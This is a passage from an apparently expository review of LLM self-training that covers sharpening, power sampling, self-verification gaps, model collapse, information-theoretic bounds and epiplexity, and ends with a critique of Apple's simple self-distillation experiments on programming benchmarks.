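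Letting the number of attempts vary by prompt reduces C/ε² to C/ε. Sampling can stop early on easy prompts, because once the model has written an answer with a probability of 10%, any more likely answer would probably have appeared within about 30 attempts.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the dependence on coverage. If y* has a probability of one in a billion, sampling from the base model will practically never find it. But the student can sample from its own probabilities as they change during training, with a bonus for trying answers whose scores would be informative. This exploration helps if the scores of some answers help predict the scores of others. In Huang and colleagues' example, each answer has d known features, and its log-probability is a weighted sum of them, up to a constant. A learner that has scored enough varied answers can estimate the d weights and work out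 which unseen answers should score highest. The coverage coefficient can grow exponentially with d, while the number of samples exploration needs grows only polynomially.

This guarantee requires y* to be more likely than the second most likely answer by some fixed ratio, because reinforcement learning has trouble separating two answers with almost equal rewards, whereas best-of-N selection just takes the one with the higher score. The guarantee also bounds only the number of samples and assumes that training finds the best-fitting model, which may be hard. Nobody has shown that a large language model's scores have the structure the guarantee requires.

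Coverage of the exact most likely text is hard to achieve, even for ordinary models. If every token of a 300-token answer has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in five million. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results in which any answer nearly as likely as y* counts as a success. In their experiments, 50 samples almost always included at least one correct answer, but this doesn't show how often they included y*.

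### Experiments with sharpening

For their main test, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from each of seven models, including four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, and kept the answer the model gave the highest probability. The six tasks covered school and competition mathematics, logical deduction, and college biology, physics and chemistry. On every task, for every model, the most likely of the 50 answers was right more often than a random sample. For each model, it also beat greedy decoding on at least one task, but not on all six. Drawing 10 or 20 answers was enough to get most of the gain.

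They then fine-tuned two of the models on their own most likely answers. Relative to its greedy decoding before training, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 12% on logical deduction and by 2% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, plus or minus 6. These results are encouraging because the gains remained when the trained models gave only one answer. But they had picked the combinations of model and task where best-of-50 selection looked most promising, and they reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a typical gain would probably be smaller.

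Karan and Du provide stronger evidence that the ability was there from the start, because they changed no parameters. Their method, power sampling, repeatedly cuts an answer at a random point, rewrites the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version by comparing likelihoods. With enough repetitions, the chance of sampling an answer is proportional to its probability under the base model raised to a chosen power. The method nearly matched versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning on checked answers on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and did better than them on programming problems outside that training.

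Tomihari and Sato had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer 500 training problems by power sampling, with a power of 4, and then trained the model on its answers. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. But much of this gain was available without training, since lowering the base model's temperature to 0.25 raised its score to 68.3%. The trained model scored 72.2% at that temperature, so a fairer estimate of what training added is about 4 points rather than 13.5. The researchers also can't fully rule out that the base models saw some of the test problems during their original training, so some of what looks like hidden ability may be memory.

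### The gap between generating and verifying

Besides using log-likelihood as the self-reward, a developer can ask the model whether its answer is correct or have it score the answer out of ten. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps using the generation-verification gap. In their main experiments, this is the accuracy of the answers that pass the model's own check minus the accuracy of all its answers. They sampled 128 answers per question from base models of many sizes. With nearly every checking method, the smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training, at least for the more reliable methods.

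The task mattered as much as the size of the model. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 solved 9% of small Sudoku puzzles, and checking its own answers raised this to 26%. Smaller versions gained nothing, even though checking a Sudoku is easy in principle. The largest version answered 41% of factual questions correctly, and checking changed this by less than a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact or didn't, so checking the answer adds little.

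When they trained models on the answers that passed, the gap shrank to almost zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Accuracy on single attempts rose, but the chance of at least one right answer in many attempts fell, as in the last column of the 60/40 table. Two models gained more in the first round than their gap could explain. The extra gain came from learning to put the final answer in the format the test required.

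Later studies disagree about how common it is to find a useful gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found such a gap on three test sets, using a majority vote as the check. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) found that models typically verified better than they solved. But *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained less from checking their own answers than from checks by other models, and that the strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing.

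Their explanation is that models tend to accept mistakes that resemble their own reasoning. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its check accepts 90% of the right answers. If the check also accepts half of the wrong ones, 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain falls to 3 points. Better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers, so the gain didn't grow with ability.

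Reasoning models may also have closed the gap already. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This fits the sharpening account quite well. If training has already made checking routine, another check has little to add, and the large gaps in older models are a poor guide to what current models could gain.

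Lu and colleagues confirmed that self-checking works better for mathematics and logic than for factual recall. More recently, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, and after training on unrelated material they lost recall faster than recognition. Models can therefore be better at recognising facts than recalling them, but mainly when they have half learned or partly forgotten those facts. Song and colleagues may have missed this gap because they averaged over questions whose answers the models mostly knew either fully or not at all.

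Davidson and colleagues also trained the models on altered versions of some of the facts. The models started giving the new answers, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new ones and the old ones. Using this kind of self-check to filter training data would let outdated answers back in.

### Likely answers that are not good

Sharpening favors likely answers, which aren't necessarily good ones. Tomihari and Sato tested an extreme case, a network with random parameters. Power sampling raised the network's self-reward as intended, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

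In trained models, length is the clearest problem, because every extra token lowers the probability of an answer. A 10-token answer with a probability of 50% per token is about 37 times as likely as a 100-token answer with a probability of 90% per token. Log-likelihood therefore favours a quick guess over careful reasoning, even when the model gives each token of the reasoning a much higher probability. Huang and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, where selecting from more samples led to shorter and worse answers.

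Talwar, Nemeth and Moss tested the objection most directly in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026). They argue that existing power samplers never get close to their target with a realistic amount of computing, and work mainly by picking out likely texts. They therefore trained models to match the fourth power of the base model's probabilities and tracked how close the models came. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

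| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Best-of-N by average log-probability | Trained towards the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 39.0% | 63.1% | 67.2% | Collapsed into very short answers |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 38.9% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 43.6% |

The base model had by far the most room to improve, and nearly all of its gain came from a lower temperature and simple selection. When training targeted the sharpened distribution more accurately, its performance collapsed. The two instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to write answers of a sensible length, did not collapse under the same training, but only one clearly benefited. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 35.9% to 41.0%, while the other model's score hardly changed.

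Power sampling shows a similar limit on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved 10.0%, the same as with ordinary sampling and slightly less than with greedy decoding. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling beat ordinary sampling but only matched greedy decoding. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

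A small amount of sharpening is easier to defend. Talwar and colleagues found that a power of 1.5 increased the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved at least once in many attempts, while higher powers reduced it. The 60/40 example can't produce this pattern because it has only two answers. Suppose instead that one wrong answer has a probability of 30%, the right answer has 25%, and 45 other wrong answers have 1% each. Squaring raises the right answer to 40% because it nearly eliminates the rare mistakes. The fourth power gives the right answer only 33%, and the eighth only 19%, because most of the probability moves to the leading wrong answer. At low powers, sharpening works much like truncation and helps even though the most likely answer is wrong.

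The choice of self-reward also makes a large difference. Huang and colleagues generally got larger gains when they divided the log-likelihood by the length of the answer, or chose the most common final answer, than when they used plain log-likelihood. But choosing the best score or the best power requires some answers whose correctness is already known, as does choosing the teacher's weight in ridge regression.

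## The view that lasting gains need an outside signal

Sceptics of self-training think it normally needs answers from outside the model. Li and colleagues argue that synthetic data improves a model only while something outside the model, such as a test, a proof checker or a judge that never changes, adds information about the task. They expect a model trained in a closed loop, without such a signal, to get worse.

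### How much a signal can add

Their argument extends the data processing inequality, by which a student can't hold more information about a task than its teacher. As before, X is the truth about the task, Z the current model and Z′ the next one, and S now stands for the signal. The next model comes from Z, S and some random numbers that have no connection to the task, so it can hold no more information than Z and S hold together:

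I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z, S)

The right-hand side splits into what the current model holds and what the signal adds for someone who already has the model:

I(X; Z, S) = I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z)

Putting the two lines together gives the bound:

I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z)

Without an outside signal, the last term is zero, so the model can at best stay as good as it was. In practice it usually gets slightly worse each round, because samples are finite and training is imperfect.

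The last term measures only information that is new to the model, so an accurate signal can still add nothing. If a model is undecided between two answers, an answer key adds one bit. If the model is already 99% sure, and its confidence is justified, the same key adds only about 0.08 bits on average. A judgment from an identical copy of the model adds nothing, however often it is right.

The gains from a fixed signal also run out. If the same frozen judge guides every round, every later model is derived from the first model and that judge, so it can't contain more information than they did at the start. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes this pattern in models that retrain on outputs a verifier has accepted. The models improve in the short term, but in the long run they converge to what the verifier contains, and a biased verifier pulls them away from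 the truth.

But even a weak signal can make a large difference. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports an arithmetic experiment in which a student trained on 10 million unchecked outputs was worse than the model that generated them, even though it had 50 times as many examples as the generator had learned from. When a perfect verifier selected the examples, accuracy nearly doubled. The student started to beat the generator when selection quality reached about 0.6, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect.

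### A judge that came to reject nearly everything

Li and colleagues saw a closed loop fail when they trained a judge model to decide whether another model's reply met criteria such as being concise or following the requested format. In one version, the judge had to infer the criteria from the conversation, and the team retrained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. The judge accepted fewer replies each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the replies never changed. Its criticisms looked plausible at each step, so nothing inside the loop revealed the problem.

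This fits the bound, since a judge that rejects everything gives no information about which replies are good. But the bound doesn't explain why the judge became harsher rather than more lenient. Exact copying would have left its expected acceptance rate roughly unchanged, so something in the procedure probably favoured rejection. Li and colleagues describe the case briefly and give no figures, so it is a useful illustration but weak evidence.

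They also cite a system from the AI company Anthropic that pairs a generator with a separate evaluator that stays fixed. It did much better than a single model doing both jobs, but that comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the evaluator being fixed and how much from it being separate.

### Model collapse

Research on model collapse provides much better evidence that closed loops decline. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models trains on data from earlier ones and information about the original data is gradually lost. Rare material disappears first. Later, the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often have much less variety.

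The random drift that can take a 70/30 model to 100/0 is enough to cause this. Suppose 1 in 1,000 texts concerns some rare subject, and each generation trains on 1,000 texts from the one before. The subject then has a 37% chance of disappearing for good in the first round. After enough generations, this simplified process always ends with a single repeated output. Models that are too simple for the data, or that train imperfectly, add further errors.

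Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, fine-tuned the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

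Some of the narrowing in this experiment probably came from sharpening, not just copying, because the models wrote their continuations with beam search, which looks for likely text instead of sampling at random. The loop was also partly open, even though the experiment is a well-known example of a closed one. Every generation continued passages of real text, and the researchers used real validation data to choose the base model for later generations.

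It also discarded most or all of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with letting data accumulate, adding each new batch of synthetic data to the original data and all earlier batches. The paper analysed linear regression without a penalty, with fresh random noise in every batch of labels, whereas the ridge students discussed earlier learned from exact predictions without fresh noise. The table shows the expected error as a multiple of the first model's, with approximate values in the middle column.

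| Model | New data replace old | Only the latest model's data, but more each round | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5th | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

When data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the pool at that point, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Keeping the original data therefore prevents collapse, but no number in the table is below 1, so the later models are never better than the first, as the sceptics would predict.

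Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in small language models trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Loss on held-out stories rose over the generations when new data replaced old, and stayed level or fell when data accumulated. The falls may simply reflect longer training, because the accumulating datasets were larger. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic, but they were useful because they came from outside the loop. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and its images lost details such as glasses.

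### Where the collapse debate stands

Some of the disagreement since then has been over what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on developers deleting all their old data, which they consider unrealistic. They still consider the loss of rare material a serious problem.

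Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a model that estimates the average and spread of a bell curve from a growing pool of data. Each new batch mixes fresh real data with the model's own samples, and the model can't tell them apart. The estimates converge to the true values if and only if a certain sum grows without limit. Each round adds to this sum the real share of the new batch multiplied by that batch's share of the whole pool.

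With batches of equal size, the batch in round t makes up roughly 1/t of the pool. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so even 1% is enough for the estimates to recover fully. If the real share shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the sum stays finite and the estimates never fully recover. Convergence can be very slow when more than half of each batch is synthetic. With no fresh real data, keeping the old data holds the expected squared error of the average to at most twice its starting value, but the error doesn't approach zero. Lasting improvement in this model therefore requires fresh real data.

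On real text, the effect depends on the dataset. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, fine-tuned small language models over 20 generations. On one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of each new batch was synthetic. Larger synthetic shares led to larger declines, up to a share of about half. On tweets by senators, the declines were small. Across hundreds of smaller collections, declines were generally larger when the vocabulary was more varied and smaller when the text was of higher quality.

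Other results are less reassuring. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard assumptions, then constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. A survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) includes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better, though better generalisation is a stricter test than bounded error. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) gives the main conditions for stability as a good initial model, enough real data and a suitable growth rate for the training set.

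*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. This seems right for models that simply imitate their predecessors and discard the older data. But the collapse theorems mostly describe imitation, so the conclusion doesn't follow for a loop that selects, checks or searches. The theorems are strong evidence that copying alone won't improve a model, but much weaker evidence against sharpening.

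### Signals that are easy to overlook

If the sceptics are right, a method that appears to improve a model without new information should contain an outside signal somewhere. It often does, in one of these places:

- The choice of prompts. Even without an answer key, somebody's choice of the 500 training problems in Tomihari and Sato's experiment determined which skills the model practised. Li and colleagues point out that a new prompt can add information where a repeated one adds none.
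- A filter. The correctness check in *Ring-Zero* is easy to see, but other checks are less obvious. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, note that some self-training systems periodically use correct answers to recalibrate the model that does the checking.
- A cue in the teacher's prompt. The teacher in *Self-Distillation Zero* can pass on the verdict in its prompt to the student. Hints and retrieved documents can have the same effect.
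- Settings or checkpoints that developers pick by benchmark score. Huang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which requires a test with known answers.
- Text from another model. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, found that models can learn concepts missing from their own data by training on each other's outputs, although they also become more alike.

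Finding such a signal doesn't prove it caused the improvement. Picking the best of 16 checkpoints provides at most four bits, too few to encode the ability to program. Pass/fail verdicts on 10,000 answers provide at most 10,000 bits, or about 1.25 kilobytes. Signals this small can steer a model towards abilities it already has, but they can't be the source of everything it then does well. Sharpening and an outside signal therefore often explain the improvement together.

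Li and colleagues suggest why so few bits can have such a large effect. If a question has 1,000 equally good answers, a pass/fail check can provide up to one bit per attempt, while checking for one particular answer provides only about 0.01 bits. The pass/fail check ignores differences that don't matter. But models can also learn the wrong coarse pattern. When Li and colleagues trained a judge on correct solutions from one family of models and incorrect ones from another, it learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness. Balancing the sources fixed the problem.

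Selecting checkpoints by benchmark score can also inflate the apparent gain without improving the model. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a random error of about one percentage point, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. Retesting it on a fresh test set would remove this inflation, but the selection would still have added information from the original benchmark.

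### Information and the cost of computing

The bound relies on Shannon's measure of information, which ignores how much computation it takes to use the information. For example, a product of two primes, such as 2,021,027 = 1,009 × 2,003, determines its factors, so in Shannon's sense a table of a million such products with their factors contains no more information than the products alone. Yet anyone can easily make the table by multiplying primes, and it would help a learner that can't factor large numbers. The learner could look up the listed cases, and perhaps use them to find shortcuts.

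*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from a dataset. Among all the programs that can predict the data within the time limit, it selects the one for which the length of the program plus the length of the data after the program has compressed them is smallest. The length of that program is the epiplexity, and the length of the compressed data measures what still looks random to the learner. A table of enormous products might therefore have little epiplexity, even though it is useful for looking up answers, because a learner that finds no shortcut would see the factors as almost random.

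Simple computations can create a lot of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues generated data with cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. They used three rules, each short enough to write in a few lines of code, and trained language models to predict a row's state after 48 steps. The models learned one rule almost immediately and made no progress on another. On the third, they kept improving with more computing power, because its patterns were complicated but partly predictable.

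Their larger example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Li and colleagues would say it had an outside signal, because the rules determine who wins. But a model that has learned the rules could in principle compute every result, so the results give it no new information in Shannon's sense. The same is true of a proof checker's results if the model has learned the checker's rules. If we apply the bound literally, it allows no gain from some of the most effective signals in use.

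This is a serious weakness of the bound for mathematics, programming and games, where the answers follow from rules. The weakness matters much less for facts about the world. A model can't work out the result of a football match if neither its training data nor its prompt contains enough information to determine it.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn, but not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the epiplexity of a fixed natural dataset eventually levels off as computing power grows, after which only more data can raise it.

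### Continuing improvement or a single bounded gain

Both sides can accept that a closed loop adds no Shannon information and that computation can make existing information easier to use. They disagree about whether a closed loop can keep improving a model or can only produce a bounded, one-time gain.

Sharpening by itself gives a one-time gain. Once a model gives nearly all its probability to the answers it scores highest, there is nothing left to sharpen. For gains to continue, each new model must discover things its predecessor couldn't, so that the next round has something new to learn. AlphaZero managed this for a long time with a measure of success that never changed, whereas a language model without a checker has to rely on its own judgement, which changes whenever the model does.

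Liu and colleagues combine the two positions. They accept that self-play, in which a model sets itself tasks and solves them, can make existing information learnable, but they call loops without external data "fundamentally bounded". In the systems they review, instability or decline often followed rapid early gains. One model ended up setting problems whose answer was the input. In their small experiment with coding tasks, the epiplexity of the self-made data fluctuated from round to round instead of growing, and the model became worse at solving problems. Their setup followed a system that checks answers by running the code, so it had an outside signal and still didn't keep improving, which shows that such a signal isn't enough for lasting gains even if it is necessary.

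*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes a generator that is rewarded when its data improve a learner beyond a running average of the learner's earlier versions. The reward stayed positive and rose throughout training, and the learner's loss kept falling, while the loss of a learner that used a frozen generator stayed roughly flat. However, the loss was measured on the generator's own data, so it could have fallen partly because those data became easier. The result shows continuing progress within one training run, which is far from open-ended improvement.

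A convincing test would fix every setting in advance, withhold all labels, checks and fresh text, and compare separate runs of different lengths on a test not used in training. Gains that kept growing with the number of rounds, well beyond what sharpening the first model could achieve, would be strong evidence against the sceptics. A plateau would support them, but the total gain could still be large, because a fixed starting point can have many undiscovered consequences, as the axioms of arithmetic do.

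## A test case: training on raw samples with no filter

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Apple came close to running such a test with a method they call simple self-distillation. They gave their models no labels, checks or outside text, but they tried only one round and didn't fix every setting in advance.

### Procedure and results

The team had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems, then fine-tuned the model on its own solutions. Sampling usually used a raised temperature and truncation. The only filter removed empty answers and one-line stubs.

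The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems published between February and May 2025. Each model attempted every problem ten times, and the table shows pass@1. The fourth column compares the trained model with the untrained one at its best temperature, and the last gives the gain on v5, an older set of 374 problems. "Thinking" models write out long reasoning before they answer.

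| Model | Before | After | Gain over best base temperature | Gain on v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | – | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | – | 0.8 |

All six models improved on both sets. Changing only the temperature never raised the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct above 43.5%. The last two rows are weaker evidence because the trained and untrained models used different truncation. For example, GPT-OSS-20B ran without truncation before training and with it afterwards, so some of its 5.3-point gain may come from that change.

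Unlike in most of the sharpening experiments, the chance of at least one success in several attempts rose along with pass@1. On the hard problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from 18.3% to 33.6% at pass@1 and from 31.1% to 54.1% at pass@5. On v6, all four Qwen models gained more at pass@5 than at pass@1, which is hard to explain if training only concentrated each model's outputs on its most likely answer. The other two models gained less at pass@5, and on v5 GPT-OSS-20B's pass@5 fell slightly.

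It is harder to tell whether the students can now solve problems that were out of reach before. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, so the problem can easily look impossible. To address this, *Phantom Gains* (2026) sampled a model 1,408 times per problem on a set of competition mathematics before any further training. Among the problems the model rarely or never solved, self-training methods other than simple self-distillation detectably raised the success rate on no more than two, while training on an external teacher's answers did so on 8 to 11. Nobody seems to have tested simple self-distillation this way, so for now the safer reading is that it makes rare successes more common.

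Training on programming alone also had side effects in the smaller models. Llama's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, partly because it often wrote a block of code when the answer should have been a number. Qwen3-4B-Instruct dropped from 47.5% to 31.7% on shell programming. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their old scores on nearly every test.

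### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, only one token is right, as when a line of code has to name a particular variable. At a fork, several tokens are good, as when a function could begin equally well with a loop or a recursive call. Sampling at a low temperature is safe at locks but misses good alternatives at forks, and raising the temperature to reach them causes mistakes at locks. Ordinary decoding uses one temperature everywhere, so any setting is a compromise.

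Truncated sampling affects locks and forks differently without having to identify them. Suppose the model gives the right token at a lock a probability of 99% and each of 100 wrong tokens 0.01%. At a fork, it gives three good tokens 49%, 25% and 16%, and each of 1,000 wrong tokens 0.01%. The table shows both distributions at a temperature of 2 and then under two truncation rules.

| Step | Lock: the right token | Fork: the three good tokens |
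|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99% | 49%, 25%, 16% |
| Temperature 2 | 50% | 6%, 4%, 3% |
| Keep the 20 likeliest tokens | 84% | 40%, 28%, 23% |
| Keep the likeliest tokens that reach 80% | 100% | 44%, 31%, 25% |

The last row is the student's training target. It has no tail at either position, and the probabilities of the three good tokens at the fork are more even than before. With the settings recommended for Qwen3-30B-Instruct (temperature 0.7 and the same two truncation rules), the base model would also avoid the tail at the lock, but at the fork it would choose between only two of the three good tokens, with probabilities of 72% and 28%.

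The paper shows the same thing in the loss. For one position, and leaving out a constant, the ordinary fine-tuning loss on these samples equals

−log K + (1 − T) × H + T × D

K is the total probability that the student gives to the tokens that survive truncation, so the first term pushes probability out of the tail. H measures how evenly the student spreads its probability among the surviving tokens. Its multiplier is negative when T is above 1, so a more even spread lowers the loss. D is the mismatch between the training target and the student's tempered probabilities for the surviving tokens, and it keeps the student close to the base model's preferences. At the lock in the example, only one token survives, so H and D are zero and only the first term remains. If T is 1 and nothing is truncated, the first two terms vanish and the training target is the student's own distribution, which is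 the fixed point of naive self-training.

Measurements on the real 30B model agree with this account. After training, the model put more probability on its most likely tokens, yet raising the temperature spread its choices over more tokens than it did in the base model. But these measurements are averages over positions, and nobody had marked which tokens were correct. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) labels a position a lock if its entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, is at most 0.20, and a fork if it is at least 0.60. Entropy measures how undecided the model is, not how many good continuations exist, so a position where the model is confidently wrong would count as a lock, and truncation would make the error harder to escape.

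### Training on near-gibberish

If the method worked by teaching models from good programs, training on bad programs should make it fail. To test this, Zhang and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2 with no truncation. This corresponds to the second row of the table above, where half the choices at a lock are wrong and the three good tokens at a fork have a combined probability of only 14%. About 62% of the samples contained no extractable code, and many that began sensibly turned into a mix of languages. The training loss ended at 11.29. If that is the usual average per token, the samples were about as unpredictable as a draw from 80,000 equally likely tokens.

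The model trained on this material still reached 48.1% at pass@1 and 64.0% at pass@5, up from 42.4% and 53.5%. These figures come from the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and evaluation temperature. If each score has a random error of roughly a point, picking the best combination could by itself add about 2.5 points. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the base model, which would be surprising if training had no effect.

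The worked example suggests how training on near-gibberish can help. At the lock, the right token is still the training target about 100 times as often as any particular wrong one. The samples are terrible programs, but they preserve the model's ranking of tokens, so truncation at evaluation can remove the tail. The gains depended on that truncation working. At an evaluation temperature of 1.3, the student was worse than the base model.

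So a model can improve without correct training programs, at least when the samples are its own. The result doesn't extend to wrong answers from another source, which would carry another writer's preferences. Correctness may still help. The standard recipe gained 12.9 points, compared with 5.7 in the stress test, but truncation probably made the standard samples more correct as well as trimming their tails, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Training on only the failed programs from the standard recipe would be a cleaner test.

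### What a perfect copy could do

Zhang and colleagues are least convincing when they argue that no change to the base model's decoding could match what training achieves. Suppose a student fits its target perfectly.

 

That student, sampled at a temperature of 1, would have the same output distribution as the base model under the training settings, because those settings produced the target. In the worked example, sampling the untrained model at a temperature of 2 with the same truncation would give the last row of the table.

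Sampling the student at some other temperature τ applies a second temperature after the truncation. A surviving token with base probability p then has a probability proportional to

(p^(1/T))^(1/τ) = p^(1/(T × τ))

A decoder can do this directly to the base model by tempering the token probabilities, truncating them, and tempering them again. The published evaluations also truncate once more at the end, which the decoder can copy. This needs no training or extra runs of the model, only some arithmetic on the probabilities of each token.

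This two-stage decoder can do things that a single temperature can't. With a second temperature of 2, the fork in the example becomes 38%, 32% and 29%, while the lock stays at 100% because its wrong tokens are already gone. A single temperature of 4 with the same truncation would give the right token at the lock only 42%.

The paper's comparison didn't include such a decoder. The team varied the base model's temperature and otherwise followed its recommended settings, and their proof covers decoders that apply temperature, top-k and top-p once each, in any order. They argue that if a decoder truncated before applying temperature, the base model's ranking would still determine which tokens are kept, so a good token that it ranks too low would be lost. That is true, but a perfect student would have the same ranking and lose the same token.

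The paper's simulation illustrates the problem with five choices in a row, including one fork and three locks. The base model has an 8.3% chance of getting through at the best single temperature, and the student has a 13.8% chance. But the student's probabilities exactly match those of the base model after tempering and truncation. At a lock, for instance, the base model gives the two most likely tokens probabilities of 75% and 5.5%. Applying a temperature of 0.9 and then truncating changes these to 94.8% and 5.2%, the same as the student's. A two-stage decoder would therefore also reach 13.8% without any training.

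Training may help partly because real students do not copy their teachers perfectly. In the stress test, which used no truncation in training, a perfect student of the temperature-2 teacher, evaluated at temperature 0.9, would match the base model at 1.8 with the same final truncation. The paper accepts this equivalence for the untruncated case. So either the base model would also score about 48% at 1.8, well above its supposed ceiling of 43.5%, or the student learned something other than its exact target.

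Knowing the range of the temperature sweep would help to decide between these, but the paper's text only calls the sweep extensive. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the training samples used a temperature of 1.6 and the same truncation as the recommended settings. If the sweep went as high as 1.6, it included the policy that generated the training data, and that policy scored no more than 43.5%. Most of the 12-point advantage would then have to come from imperfect copying or from the second stage. If the sweep stopped near 1, the flat curve is only weak evidence of what decoding can do.

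Imperfect copying could plausibly help. With one sample per problem, the student sees only one token at each position and can't learn the exact probabilities there, so it has to estimate them by pooling similar positions, which is the kind of smoothing the noise-removal view describes. Comparing the student with the two-stage decoder would measure this effect, since any advantage the student still had would come from something other than the altered sampling.

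### Settings chosen on the test problems

The team searched over training and evaluation settings on LiveCodeBench v6, the same benchmark it used for the headline results. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, it tried training temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 and evaluation temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Without truncation, the product of the two temperatures predicted the score fairly well, as the formula above suggests, and the best results came when the product was near 1.2. Truncation raised the best score in these shorter runs to 49.7%.

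Known answers therefore influenced the recipe, even though none entered the training data. That can exaggerate the gain, especially because the trained models had more settings to tune than the base models. The average gain over the six models was 5.8 points on v6 and 4.7 on v5, so most of the improvement carried over to problems outside the search. However, the v5 comparison lacks a retuned base model.

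### Results from other teams

Two later papers used simple self-distillation as a baseline for their own methods. Both tried it on different models and tasks rather than repeating Apple's experiment.

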